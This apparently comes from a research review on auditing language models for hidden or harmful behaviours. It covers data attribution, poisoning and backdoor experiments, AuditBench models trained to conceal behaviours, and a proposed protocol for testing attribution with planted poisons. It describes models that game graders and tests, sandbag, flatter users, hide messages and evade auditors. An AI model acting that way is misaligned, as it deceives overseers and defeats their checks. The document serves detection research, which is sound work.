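Reddy and colleagues looked for harmful influence in data that appears harmless. They began with emergent misalignment, comparing the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples with those of the misaligned models' harmful answers. Insecure examples tended to score higher, with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Before the models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the figures were 0.431 and 0.552, close to chance. They did not remove examples and retrain in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether a few examples or many caused the misalignment.

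They did run a removal test on Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They ranked its examples by gradient similarity to a large set of unsafe responses and removed the top 20%. They then attacked the retrained models with automatically optimised strings of characters, added to harmful requests to make the model comply. Across three small models, the success rate fell from 48% to 37%, from 38% to 30% and from 48% to 41%. For one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, they also varied how much data they removed:

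| Share of data removed | Attack success, ranked by gradients | Attack success, ranked by a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 39.0% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 43.0% |

The gradual decline up to 20% suggests that many examples contribute to the behaviour. After the researchers removed about 188,000 examples, the attack still succeeded at four-fifths of its original rate. Reddy and colleagues think larger removals backfire because they delete examples that support safety. Even the 20% removal deleted 39% of a subset designed to teach safe behaviour, including a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography.

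They also cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples chosen by their gradients. Attacks then succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. This again shows only that a small set is enough to make a model more vulnerable. Removing those 100 examples from a large dataset might change very little if thousands of others have similar effects.

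A gradual decline can also mean the ranking is poor. If 1,000 examples caused the weakness and the method ranked them at random, removing 20% of the data would leave about 800 of them. The Tulu 3 result therefore makes a diffuse cause likely but doesn't prove it.

### Behaviours that filtering barely changes

Rosser and Lee have better evidence that some behaviours are caused by many training examples, because part of that evidence doesn't depend on ranking the examples. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, most of them harmless, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the top 10% or 25% of examples according to several ranking methods. For every behaviour except refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better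 than removing random examples.

Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained the word "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model less likely to validate feelings. Deleting the bold markers from all the training text did not reduce bold text in its answers either.

Rosser and Lee then trained a model on coding problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, although some were weaker, so they can't have depended on a few examples about feelings or politics. They think the model had already learned many of these habits as part of an assistant character, and that training on almost any examples of an assistant at work brings out that character. If so, an auditor would need to look for the source of those habits in data from earlier training rather than in the fine-tuning data.

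Refusal, by contrast, did not increase when the model trained only on coding problems, but it returned when the researchers added the quarter of the data that ranked highest for refusal. Its cause therefore lies in an identifiable part of the data, though not necessarily a small one.

The experiment used only 1% of the original fine-tuning data, and the resulting model gave a usable answer about half the time, compared with 98% for the released model. A full training run might teach some of the behaviours through more specific examples.

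### What each kind of cause requires of a method

When a few training examples cause a behaviour, an auditor needs high precision at the top of the ranking. If she can read 500 documents and the training set contains 250 poisoned ones, she needs the poisoned ones to be in the top 500, and the order of the other million documents is irrelevant. A counterfactual score is weak evidence of this, since the method in the earlier example missed all 100 poisons and still scored 0.958.

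For a diffuse cause, she needs accurate estimates of what large groups of examples do together. A counterfactual score can be a good guide to that. Suppose that removing example $i$ lowers the behaviour by $w_i$, that effects add up, and that the weights have mean $\bar w$ and standard deviation $s$. If a method's scores have a correlation of $c$ with the weights, and both are roughly normally distributed, the examples it ranks in the top fifth have an average weight of

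$$\bar w+1.4\,c\,s.$$

Random removal achieves $\bar w$ per example, and a perfect ranking achieves $\bar w+1.4\,s$. The method therefore achieves a fraction $c$ of the possible improvement over random removal. For an additive output and random subsets of a fixed size, $c$ is also the noise-free Pearson version of LDS, so a method that scores 0.5 on the relevant queries would achieve half of that improvement.

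This argument fails for a concentrated cause, because a few extreme weights don't resemble a normal distribution. It may also fail for emergent misalignment, where effects don't simply add up. In the experiment by Paulo and colleagues, removing a random fifth of the bad advice changed almost nothing, so an evaluator using random subsets would measure little except training noise. None of these studies reported an LDS for the harmful behaviour, so the prediction is untested.

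Random subsets also barely change the mix of good and bad data. If half of 12,000 examples are bad, the share in a random half stays within about a percentage point of 50%, so an evaluator would learn almost nothing about what happens at 25%. She could vary the mix much more by keeping or dropping whole sources of data at random, and check whether each method predicts the results.

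## What can an audit find when nobody knows the trigger or the hidden objective?

Automated auditors have found many hidden behaviours without knowing what to look for. In the largest test so far, the best tool, which prompted the model in unusual ways, led to the right answer in 58% of runs. None of the tools in that test used attribution, which normally needs an example of the bad behaviour to start from.

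### Attribution needs a query first

Attribution methods are used to find what caused a given output, so somebody has to supply the output first. The LessWrong essay *Where do LLM values come from* describes data attribution as a way to help debug known behaviours.

The scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each training example and a column for each query. For the gibberish backdoor, the 250 poisoned documents matter only in the columns for prompts that contain the trigger phrase. A perfect counterfactual score on a million ordinary prompts would be no evidence that the method is accurate in those columns. Even if it were exact there, an auditor who didn't know the trigger still wouldn't know which column to compute.

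An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by luck. If one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, a sample of 1,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of including it, and an attacker can choose a far rarer phrase.

Kowal and colleagues' method requires less prior knowledge because it attributes an internal direction such as "evil", but the auditor still has to suspect the right trait. Component attribution also requires the auditor to know what to look for. Shah and colleagues found the 25 filters behind the blue square's effect by comparing images with and without the square, so they had to know about it first.

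### Fifty-six models with something to hide

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in many ordinary replies, while others need a particular context. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests that it is generating synthetic data. These context-dependent behaviours come closest to backdoors, although their trigger is a kind of situation rather than a fixed phrase.

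The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model to conceal it. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model showed the behaviour. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again on conversations with the admissions edited out. A stronger version of this concealment training, called KTO, also penalised the original admissions.

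The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and set its system prompt, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool set-ups, for a total of 11,648 runs.

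| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many openings, and the target continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | A helper model sets up many conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A helper model writes many questions along with the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
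| None | The agent can only chat | 35.5% |
| The first three tools without a helper | The agent writes each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads conversations that another automated auditor has already had with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent sees extra replies from the target with its internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The other four tools also used the target's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders list the features that are active, the logit lens turns intermediate activity into likely next words, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe activity in words. The fourth tool, a second kind of steering, pushed the target towards the replies it gives when its answer has to begin with a confession.

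Results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on transcripts and given the stronger concealment training. On that hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

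Tools that used internal activity followed the same pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but made little difference on transcript-trained models with weaker concealment. They lowered success by nearly four percentage points on both groups with stronger concealment.

### Why prompting worked best

Much of text completion's lead comes from the document-trained models, where it reached 86.6% with weaker concealment and 82.6% with stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. A model just trained on 40,000 documents about its own odd behaviour tends to write more of the same when it continues plain text. If a pretraining corpus contained only a few hundred poisoned documents, their content would probably show up in the model's completions far less often.

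User sampling, which has the target model write the user's side of the conversation, produced the result most relevant to triggers. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered the target's bias in favour of Anthropic researchers, and no tool that used internal activity helped. With user sampling, the target generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, which in effect revealed the context that set off the bias. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

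The helper model also made the search much wider, because it wrote 20 or 100 inputs at a time. The agent could use sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles only on a fixed set of 50 general prompts. If a behaviour needs a special context, activity recorded without that context may contain little trace of the behaviour. The comparison is therefore partly between a wide search and a narrow one, and it doesn't show that internal activity is less informative than text.

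Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether their outputs contained good evidence or were enough for a model to guess the behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests did not always help the agent, often because it didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. The agent with plain text completion succeeded only about 15% of the time on document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed.

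Other tools gave the agent false leads. Honesty steering made models report misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent then spent its time investigating it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with some behaviours, raising detection of excessive deference to users from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but it lowered detection of the animal-welfare behaviour from 60 to 37.

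The agent sometimes had good evidence and still reached the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Another model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. The agent read a direct description of this behavior and mistook it for sycophancy.

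The same kind of tool worked when the hint happened to be more useful. Chat alone exposed a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. Features related to AI governance exposed it in eight, activation oracles in 14, and two of the scaffolded tools in 15 each.

These success rates are generous in that every target had a hidden behaviour, the agent was told to find one, and nine wrong guesses out of ten carried no penalty. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. The results also come from a single investigator model, and the choice of investigator may matter a good deal. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that auditors based on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 disagreed widely about how often the same DeepSeek model complied with harmful requests. Giving auditors extra resources had no consistent effect.

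### Finding a behaviour without its trigger

Two newer methods look for a hidden behaviour by training the model a little further. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small set of add-on weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same add-on to a new model built from the same base and ask it general questions.

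On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 44% for the best tool that used internal activity. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method overall, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for scaffolded text completion, which reduces the lead to about one point.

Their hardest target had a hidden objective. Its creators had trained it to exploit the flaws of the model that grades its answers, through dozens of separate habits, and to conceal this. With the add-on, its answers disclosed 16 of 52 habits, compared with two without it. They never disclosed that it was trying to please the grader, so an auditor would still have had to work out the objective.

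The add-on also worked on models that comply with harmful requests if the request is in a secret code. A summary of the models' answers identified this compliance in 57.8% of attempts, but the answers never mentioned the code. False alarms were common in a test on two models that deliberately underperform. With the add-on, these two models described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses, but models that misbehave in other ways also described it in 15.8% of theirs.

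Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from a suspected behaviour. They train the model on a few hundred blatant examples of it, but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. If $e(p)$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour afterwards, they compute

$$R(p)=\frac{e(p)}{e(1)},$$

which compares restricted training with full training. The idea is that a model which already has the behaviour somewhere needs fewer changes to show it everywhere, so $R$ will be higher than in a control model.

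The first test used five models that misbehaved only when told in the system prompt that nobody would review their replies. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. After training that updated 5% of the weights, each of the five showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than its control did.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier large search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hasn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two.

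The separation is clean, but Kane and colleagues have not established the method's error rates. The method tests one suspicion at a time and does not recover the trigger, so an auditor who wants to trace the behaviour to its training data has the right answer to attribute but the wrong prompt. TracIn did much worse with that combination in the earlier experiment with the two-part backdoor.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

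The same kinds of tools did worse on ordinary behaviours. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE that samples 30 responses from a model to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations. A language model reads the responses and flags anything unexpected. An agent then makes different edits to the prompt and measures how often the flagged behaviour occurs after each one.

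In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program with a function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. Called with 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in one of 30, so the original names were causing the mistake.

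The test measures whether a tool helps predict such results. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a claim that an edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It gives the probability that the claim is true. Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15, so that each claim was clearly true or false. The false claims are plausible because the agent had chosen to try those edits.

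Some predictors were given only the conversation. Others could also make up to five calls to activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of the model's activity at a chosen word. All three kinds of tool had been useful in earlier audits of fine-tuned models, but none improved the predictions here. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, with various limits on tool use, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero.

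The result held for a second target model and for predictors from OpenAI and Google. It also held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings for each tool. The tools sometimes changed the predictor's predictions, but made them worse about as often as they made them better. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would alter and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit actually affected the behaviour.

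This is strong evidence about reading activations, but not about attribution in general. The predictors were not allowed to change anything inside the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. That rule excludes ablation-based methods such as COAR. Karvonen and colleagues also leave open whether tools based on the model's weights would do better.

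CHIVE finds its own queries, which helps when searching for unknown behaviours. On 4,714 prompts it produced 1,408 investigations of Gemma. But it considers only behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt in its sample. It could easily investigate a reliable backdoor, but only if a prompt in the sample already contained the trigger.

### Planted behaviours and ordinary ones

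Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier audits to the traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model. Narrow training on a secret word, for example, can make that word show up in the model's activity even when it isn't in the prompt, so an auditor can look for content that the prompt doesn't explain. For an ordinary behaviour such as the `randomNum` mistake, the cause is already in the prompt, so a tool that finds parameter names in the model's activity adds nothing. Success on planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain ordinary ones.

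The failure on ordinary behaviours is also only weak evidence against using these tools to look for hidden ones. The predictor in CHIVE is given a behaviour and a possible cause and has to judge whether they are connected. The agent in AuditBench starts with neither and mostly needs a good first guess. The tasks and the models both differ, so it is hard to know how much of the gap in results comes from planting the behaviours.

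The gap may also be smaller than it looks. AuditBench found a clear benefit only for document-trained models with the weaker concealment, although Karvonen and colleagues describe the benefit in earlier audits as clear.

Planted behaviours also differ a lot in how easy they are to read. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted their seven training methods so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. Some versions were still much easier to read than others using activation oracles, steering and two kinds of lens.

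The quirks were often harder to read when the researchers mixed them into the model's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to read in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Planting documents in a pretraining corpus, as an attacker might, is more like mixing a quirk into training than adding it afterwards. AuditBench may therefore overstate how easy such a backdoor would be to find. However, Szablewski and colleagues worked only with models of about a billion parameters.

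### Searching for the query itself

Several methods use patterns in attribution scores to look for suspicious inputs or examples. Each depends on an assumption that an auditor can't easily check in advance.

| Method | What it looks for | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering attribution patterns | Groups of prompts whose answers changed in the same direction as groups of training examples | The auditor has the model from before and after the training stage, and her prompts already show the change |
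| Flagging unusual influence (FIT) | Inputs with a cluster of very influential training examples | An attacked input is among those she checks, and the poisons are numerous enough to form a cluster but still rare |
| Looking for the strongest feature | Training examples that strongly support each other | The trigger is stronger than any natural feature shared by as many examples, at the chosen kept fraction |

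Goodfire tried clustering on OLMo 2 7B, the model that had learned to comply with harmful requests during preference training. The researchers took random training pairs and random prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, they computed how the model's answer had changed during training and compared that change with the difference between the accepted and rejected responses in each pair. Two of the clusters contained prompts where the model had started to comply with harmful requests. The matching training pairs favoured compliance in one cluster and refusal in the other. Other clusters were about formatting and longer greetings.

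So the method found a harmful change without anyone specifying it. However, the researchers knew about that change when they interpreted the clusters, and they don't claim that clustering alone would have led them to the specific combination of a harmful request and a formatting instruction. A backdoor would be even harder to find, because a good one leaves the answers to ordinary prompts unchanged.

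An auditor can use FIT without guessing the kind of trigger, but FIT has to score the whole training set for every input it checks. To reduce the computation for a language model, Hammoudeh and Lowd first ranked all the inputs using very few checkpoints, then ran the full calculation on only a small fraction of those inputs, such as the top 10%. This makes it practical to check more inputs, which improves the odds of including a triggered one.

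The search by Khaddaj and colleagues uses the training examples as queries, so the auditor doesn't need a triggered input. An auditor could try the same with FIT, using training documents as queries instead of test prompts, because each of the 250 gibberish documents contains both the trigger phrase and the nonsense that follows it. Doing this for 260 billion tokens would take an enormous amount of compute. It also works only if the training data contains examples of the behaviour. The 40,000 documents in AuditBench describe a model's behaviour without being examples of it, and other objectives might come from rewards during training rather than from any document.

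Some defences combine many models to guarantee that an attack with fewer than a certain number of poisoned examples cannot change the result. They do this without identifying the poisoned examples. Khaddaj and colleagues note that this requires that common features alone give good accuracy. In real data, many useful features appear in only a few examples, so the guarantee covers only small attacks unless the developer accepts a less accurate model.

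No published study appears to have measured how well data or component attribution finds a hidden objective that the auditor did not already know. AuditBench included neither kind of attribution in its 13 set-ups, and Goodfire did not score its clusters. In the nearest result, Kowal and colleagues traced the backdoor in their toy story-writing model without using knowledge of the trigger. A larger test is possible because Sheshadri and colleagues released the training data for their 56 models.

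## How should attribution be tested on rare causes?

The most direct test is to plant rare causes of known size, check whether each attribution method finds them, and retrain the model without whatever that method found. The test can include a counterfactual score, but the evaluator has to compute it on queries that contain the trigger and choose interventions that sometimes switch off the planted behaviour.

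1. Plant causes of several sizes, from single examples to several hundred, along with harmless decoys that contain the same trigger.
2. Fix each method's settings and scores before any retraining.
3. Score triggered and ordinary queries separately, and report the worst result next to the mean.
4. Count how many planted examples and decoys each method ranks within a fixed review budget.
5. Retrain on subsets chosen so that some of the models have the behaviour and others don't.
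6. Delete each method's top-ranked examples, retrain several times, and compare the results with random deletion.

### What to plant

A method can do well on causes of one size and badly on causes of another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents were in its top 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. A lower base rate can't explain these drops, because the model always learned 50 facts and each fact's documents always made up 2% of the training set.

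The evaluator should also find out how many examples it takes to teach each behaviour. Planting slightly more than that number tests whether a method can find a barely sufficient cause, and planting several times as many tests whether it can handle saturation. The smallest plants need behaviours that one or a few examples can teach, such as an invented fact, because one document would not install the gibberish backdoor.

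A cause's share of the data matters as well as its count. In their contamination experiment, Dagli and colleagues leaked only 22, 45 or 68 distinct mathematics problems, but they copied each one 100 times into a pool of about 22,600 examples. The copies made up roughly 10% to 30% of the pool, so they were not rare.

Decoys prevent a method from passing the test just by searching for the trigger. For every real document, Yu and colleagues added one distractor written in the same format as the queries but about an irrelevant function. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero at every size. In their backdoor experiment, Li and colleagues put the trigger into the decoys and used four interchangeable versions of it, so that no single string identified the poisons.

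The evaluator has to check that the decoys don't help teach the backdoor, because clean examples can. When Li and colleagues deleted all 500 decoys and retrained, the attack succeeded 81.1% of the time, compared with 80.9% before. The evaluator should also check that the trigger is specific. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled their trigger and confirmed that these phrases did not activate the backdoor.

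### Reporting the worst result

The evaluator should report one counterfactual score for ordinary queries and a separate one for the queries that trigger each planted cause. An auditor doesn't know what kind of cause she will face, so a method's lowest score across the planted causes is as relevant to her as its mean.

The lowest single-query score is too noisy to use. Suppose a method's true score is 0.5 on each of 100 queries, and the evaluator estimates each score from 50 subsets. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 0.2 by chance alone. The evaluator should therefore average the scores over each plant's queries, then report the lowest average.

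### Recall within a review budget

Let $P$ be the set of planted examples, $D$ the set of decoys, and $T_B$ the $B$ examples that a method ranks highest on a triggered query. Then

$$\text{recall at }B=\frac{|T_B\cap P|}{|P|},\qquad \text{decoy false-positive rate}=\frac{|T_B\cap D|}{|D|}.$$

The budget $B$ is the number of examples an auditor has time to read. Yu and colleagues set it to the number of right documents, which makes recall and precision equal. An auditor doesn't know that number in practice, so a fixed budget such as 500 is more realistic. The decoy rate is informative only when compared with the rate for other innocent examples. If decoys reach the top 500 much more often, the method is probably responding to the trigger instead of the cause.

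AUPRC summarises the ranking without requiring a choice of budget. If the planted examples have ranks $r_1<r_2<\dots<r_k$, one standard way to calculate it is

$$\text{AUPRC}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{j}{r_j}.$$

Two planted examples at ranks 1 and 4, for instance, give (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If a share $\pi$ of the documents is poisoned, and a detector catches a share $r$ of the poisons and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the innocent documents, its precision is

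$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose 250 of a million documents are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones, so its precision is 2.2%. Reaching 50% precision would require a false-positive rate of about 0.02%.

The problem is much worse in a pretraining corpus. The poisoned documents in Souly et al. averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents were the same length, the 260-billion-token corpus would contain about 155 million of them, and the same detector would flag 1.5 million clean documents along with 225 poisoned ones.

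AUROC does not reflect this difference. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.995 on either corpus, but its top 500 would contain about 147 of the 250 poisons in the smaller corpus and only about 45 in the larger one. Reading only the top 500 in the smaller corpus gives a precision of 29%, so a fixed 1% threshold can be a poor way to use a good ranking.

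### Choosing the interventions

Retraining on random subsets that all keep the same fraction of the training data may never remove the behaviour, as happened with the 2,500 poisoned images in one of the CIFAR-10 experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues. The evaluator should therefore try several fractions, retrain a few models at each, and count how many show the behaviour. The most useful fraction is one where about half the models show it, because the variance of the outcome is $p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of models show the behaviour, and this is largest at $p = 1/2$.

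Since she planted the poisons, she can also vary their number separately from the clean data. In the earlier illustration with 500 poisons and a threshold of 100, every model retrained on a random half of the data had the backdoor. She could instead keep 90% of the clean data every time and include 0, 50, 100, 200 or 500 poisons, so that some models are trained with fewer poisons than the threshold and others with more.

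This is a form of stratified sampling, in which the evaluator divides the possible subsets into strata and decides how many to draw from each. It also works on data without a planted cause, if she suspects that certain examples belong together. She could drop all the documents from one website, a cluster of near-duplicates, or the examples that a method ranks highest. If she uses the methods she is testing to choose the groups, she should include groups from all of them and add some random groups, or the test will favour the method whose groups she chose.

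She can still recover the average over ordinary subsets by reweighting. Suppose she suspects a group of five documents. An ordinary subset is a random half of the documents, so it omits all five with probability 1/32, or about three times in 100. She might instead draw 50 subsets that omit the group and 50 that don't. She then gives each of the second 50 a weight 31 times that of each of the first 50, and uses these weights in the means, variances and covariance that make up the correlation. If the outcomes vary equally in both sets, the reweighted average from these 100 subsets is only about as precise as one from 53 ordinary subsets.

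Reweighting also brings back the original blind spot. For a group of 100 poisons, the stratum that omits all of them gets a weight of $2^{-100}$, so a method's failure there has almost no effect on the average. The evaluator should therefore report each stratum separately and use the reweighted average only for comparison with published scores.

### The removal test

Finding the planted examples is not enough, because some of them may have had little to do with the behaviour in this particular model. To check, the evaluator deletes a method's top-ranked examples, retrains, and measures the behaviour on triggered queries that she did not use for the ranking. A convenient scale is

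$$E=\frac{a_{\text{random}}-a_{\text{method}}}{a_{\text{random}}-a_{\text{all}}},$$

where each $a$ is the attack's success rate after a deletion: the same number of random examples, the method's choices, or every planted example. A value of 0 means the method did no better than chance, and 1 means it did as well as deleting all the poisons.

In the backdoor results of Li and colleagues, the ratio for TracIn with the answer logit is (80.9 − 5.3)/(80.9 − 5.0), or 0.996, and the ratio for TRAK is −0.003. Accuracy on clean questions fell by only 0.1 points after the TracIn deletion, so a general decline in the model's performance does not explain why the backdoor disappeared.

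*TraceGuard* (2026) compares its filter for poisoned multimodal data with another useful control, which deletes the same number of examples but chooses them by simpler measures of similarity and density. Neither this control nor random deletion suppressed the attacks as well as the filter did. With such a control, an evaluator could tell whether attribution adds anything to a search for odd-looking examples.

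The evaluator should report results for every retrained model, because averages can mislead. When Li and colleagues deleted the examples ranked highest by hidden-state similarity, the attack's success rate over three runs averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 41 points, as would happen if two models kept the backdoor and one lost it. Small deletions can also produce odd results. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with mislabelled images, deleting a random 1% of the training images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but deleting a random 5% lowered it by only 0.8 points.

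For component attribution, the evaluator knows which examples she planted but not which components the model used to learn from them. She therefore can't compute recall or AUPRC and must rely mainly on the removal test. She would ablate the top-ranked components together, compare the result with ablating the same number of random components, and check whether ordinary performance suffers. During scoring, she should also ablate suspected groups jointly, because components that back each other up will score low if each is ablated alone.

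### An invented example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 clean examples, half with weight +1 and half with weight −1 on every query. It also has ten poisons, which have weight +5 on triggered queries and 0 on ordinary ones, and ten decoys, which have weight 0 on every query. The weights are additive, and one query in 100 is triggered. On a triggered query, the margin in favour of the attacker's answer is 30 with the full training set, and the backdoor fails if the margin drops below zero.

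Method A assigns the correct weight to every clean example but zero to the poisons. Method B assigns the correct weight to all the poisons and a quarter of the clean examples, and zero to the other clean examples. A third method is a trigger detector, which assigns 1 to every example that contains the trigger and 0 to everything else.

The table uses Pearson correlations without noise. For the whole-group column, the evaluator drops all ten poisons together in half of the subsets and independently does the same with the decoys.

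| | Method A | Method B | Trigger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDS over all queries | 0.999 | 0.501 | 0.003 |
| Triggered queries, random halves | 0.894 | 0.632 | 0.316 |
| Triggered queries, whole groups dropped | 0.535 | 0.886 | 0.598 |
| Poisons in the top 10 | 0 | 10 | About 5 |
| Decoys in the top 10 | 0 | 0 | About 5 |
| Margin after deleting the top 10 | 20 | −20 | About 5 |

Method A easily scores highest on LDS, and it still leads when the evaluator considers only triggered queries. Separating the queries is therefore not enough in this example. The ranking changes when she drops the poisons as a group, and the removal test gives the same new ranking. Deleting ten random examples would leave the margin at about 29.5, so A's deletion does have an effect, but it doesn't disable the backdoor.

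### Which parts are already in use

Existing studies already use most of these steps, though not all together.

| Study | What the researchers planted | Parts of the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 500 poisons and 500 decoys among 4,000 clean examples | Separate results for triggered and clean queries, precision at fixed budgets, decoy rate, removal with controls |
| Yu and colleagues | 50 invented facts with 1 to 50 documents each | Several sizes, distractors, recall at a budget, removal test on another dataset |
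| Jiao and colleagues | Fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones | Decoys, AUPRC, removal of the top 30 examples |
| Dagli and colleagues | 22, 45 or 68 leaked problems | Several sizes, models without the leak, separate results for leaked and other problems, recall at fixed budgets |

Khaddaj and colleagues supply another part of the test. When a backdoor was saturated, they changed the fraction of training data kept. No published study appears to combine all these parts, or to report LDS on triggered queries for the same poisoned models.

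### Are planted causes too easy to find?

Planted causes may be easier to find than natural ones because fine-tuning leaves traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They had planted false beliefs in 20 of them, and the other 13 came from other researchers and had various planted behaviours. They compared each model's internal activity with that of the original model on the first five tokens of random web text. An automated auditor given these comparisons identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best auditor that could only chat with the models. Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces.

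These results are about reading a model's activity, but a similar problem could affect attribution tests if the planted examples all share a subject or style that sets them apart from the rest of the data.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten planted ones greatly reduced the traces, though it also weakened the false beliefs in one model. But Szablewski and colleagues later found no consistent effect when they compared mixed and unmixed models whose planted behaviours were about equally strong. In two of the eight comparisons, mixing made the behaviour substantially harder for activation oracles to identify. It made the behaviour easier to identify in two others and made little difference in the remaining four.

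Teaching a behaviour through another model's answers hid it better, cutting the oracles' success rate from 41% to 16%. Models trained this way could provide harder tests for component attribution. They are less suitable for testing data attribution, because the planted documents are no longer in the final model's training data and it is harder to say which of the other model's answers should count as the cause.

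Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking each model with a planted behaviour against the original model. The behaviour should appear when, and only when, the trigger is present. General knowledge and conversation should stay intact, and neither the model's reasoning nor its activity should reveal that the behaviour was planted. Mixing in chat data made the model's reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's in all six of their comparisons, so they advise against it unless there is another reason to do it.

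The researchers recommend averaging the planted model's weights with the original model's instead. In a model with a planted age bias, reversing a fifth of the change in the weights left the bias about as strong as before. For data attribution, though, the averaging becomes part of training, so a removal test has to repeat it after every retraining. They also warn that people could over-optimise for their criteria without making the models more realistic.

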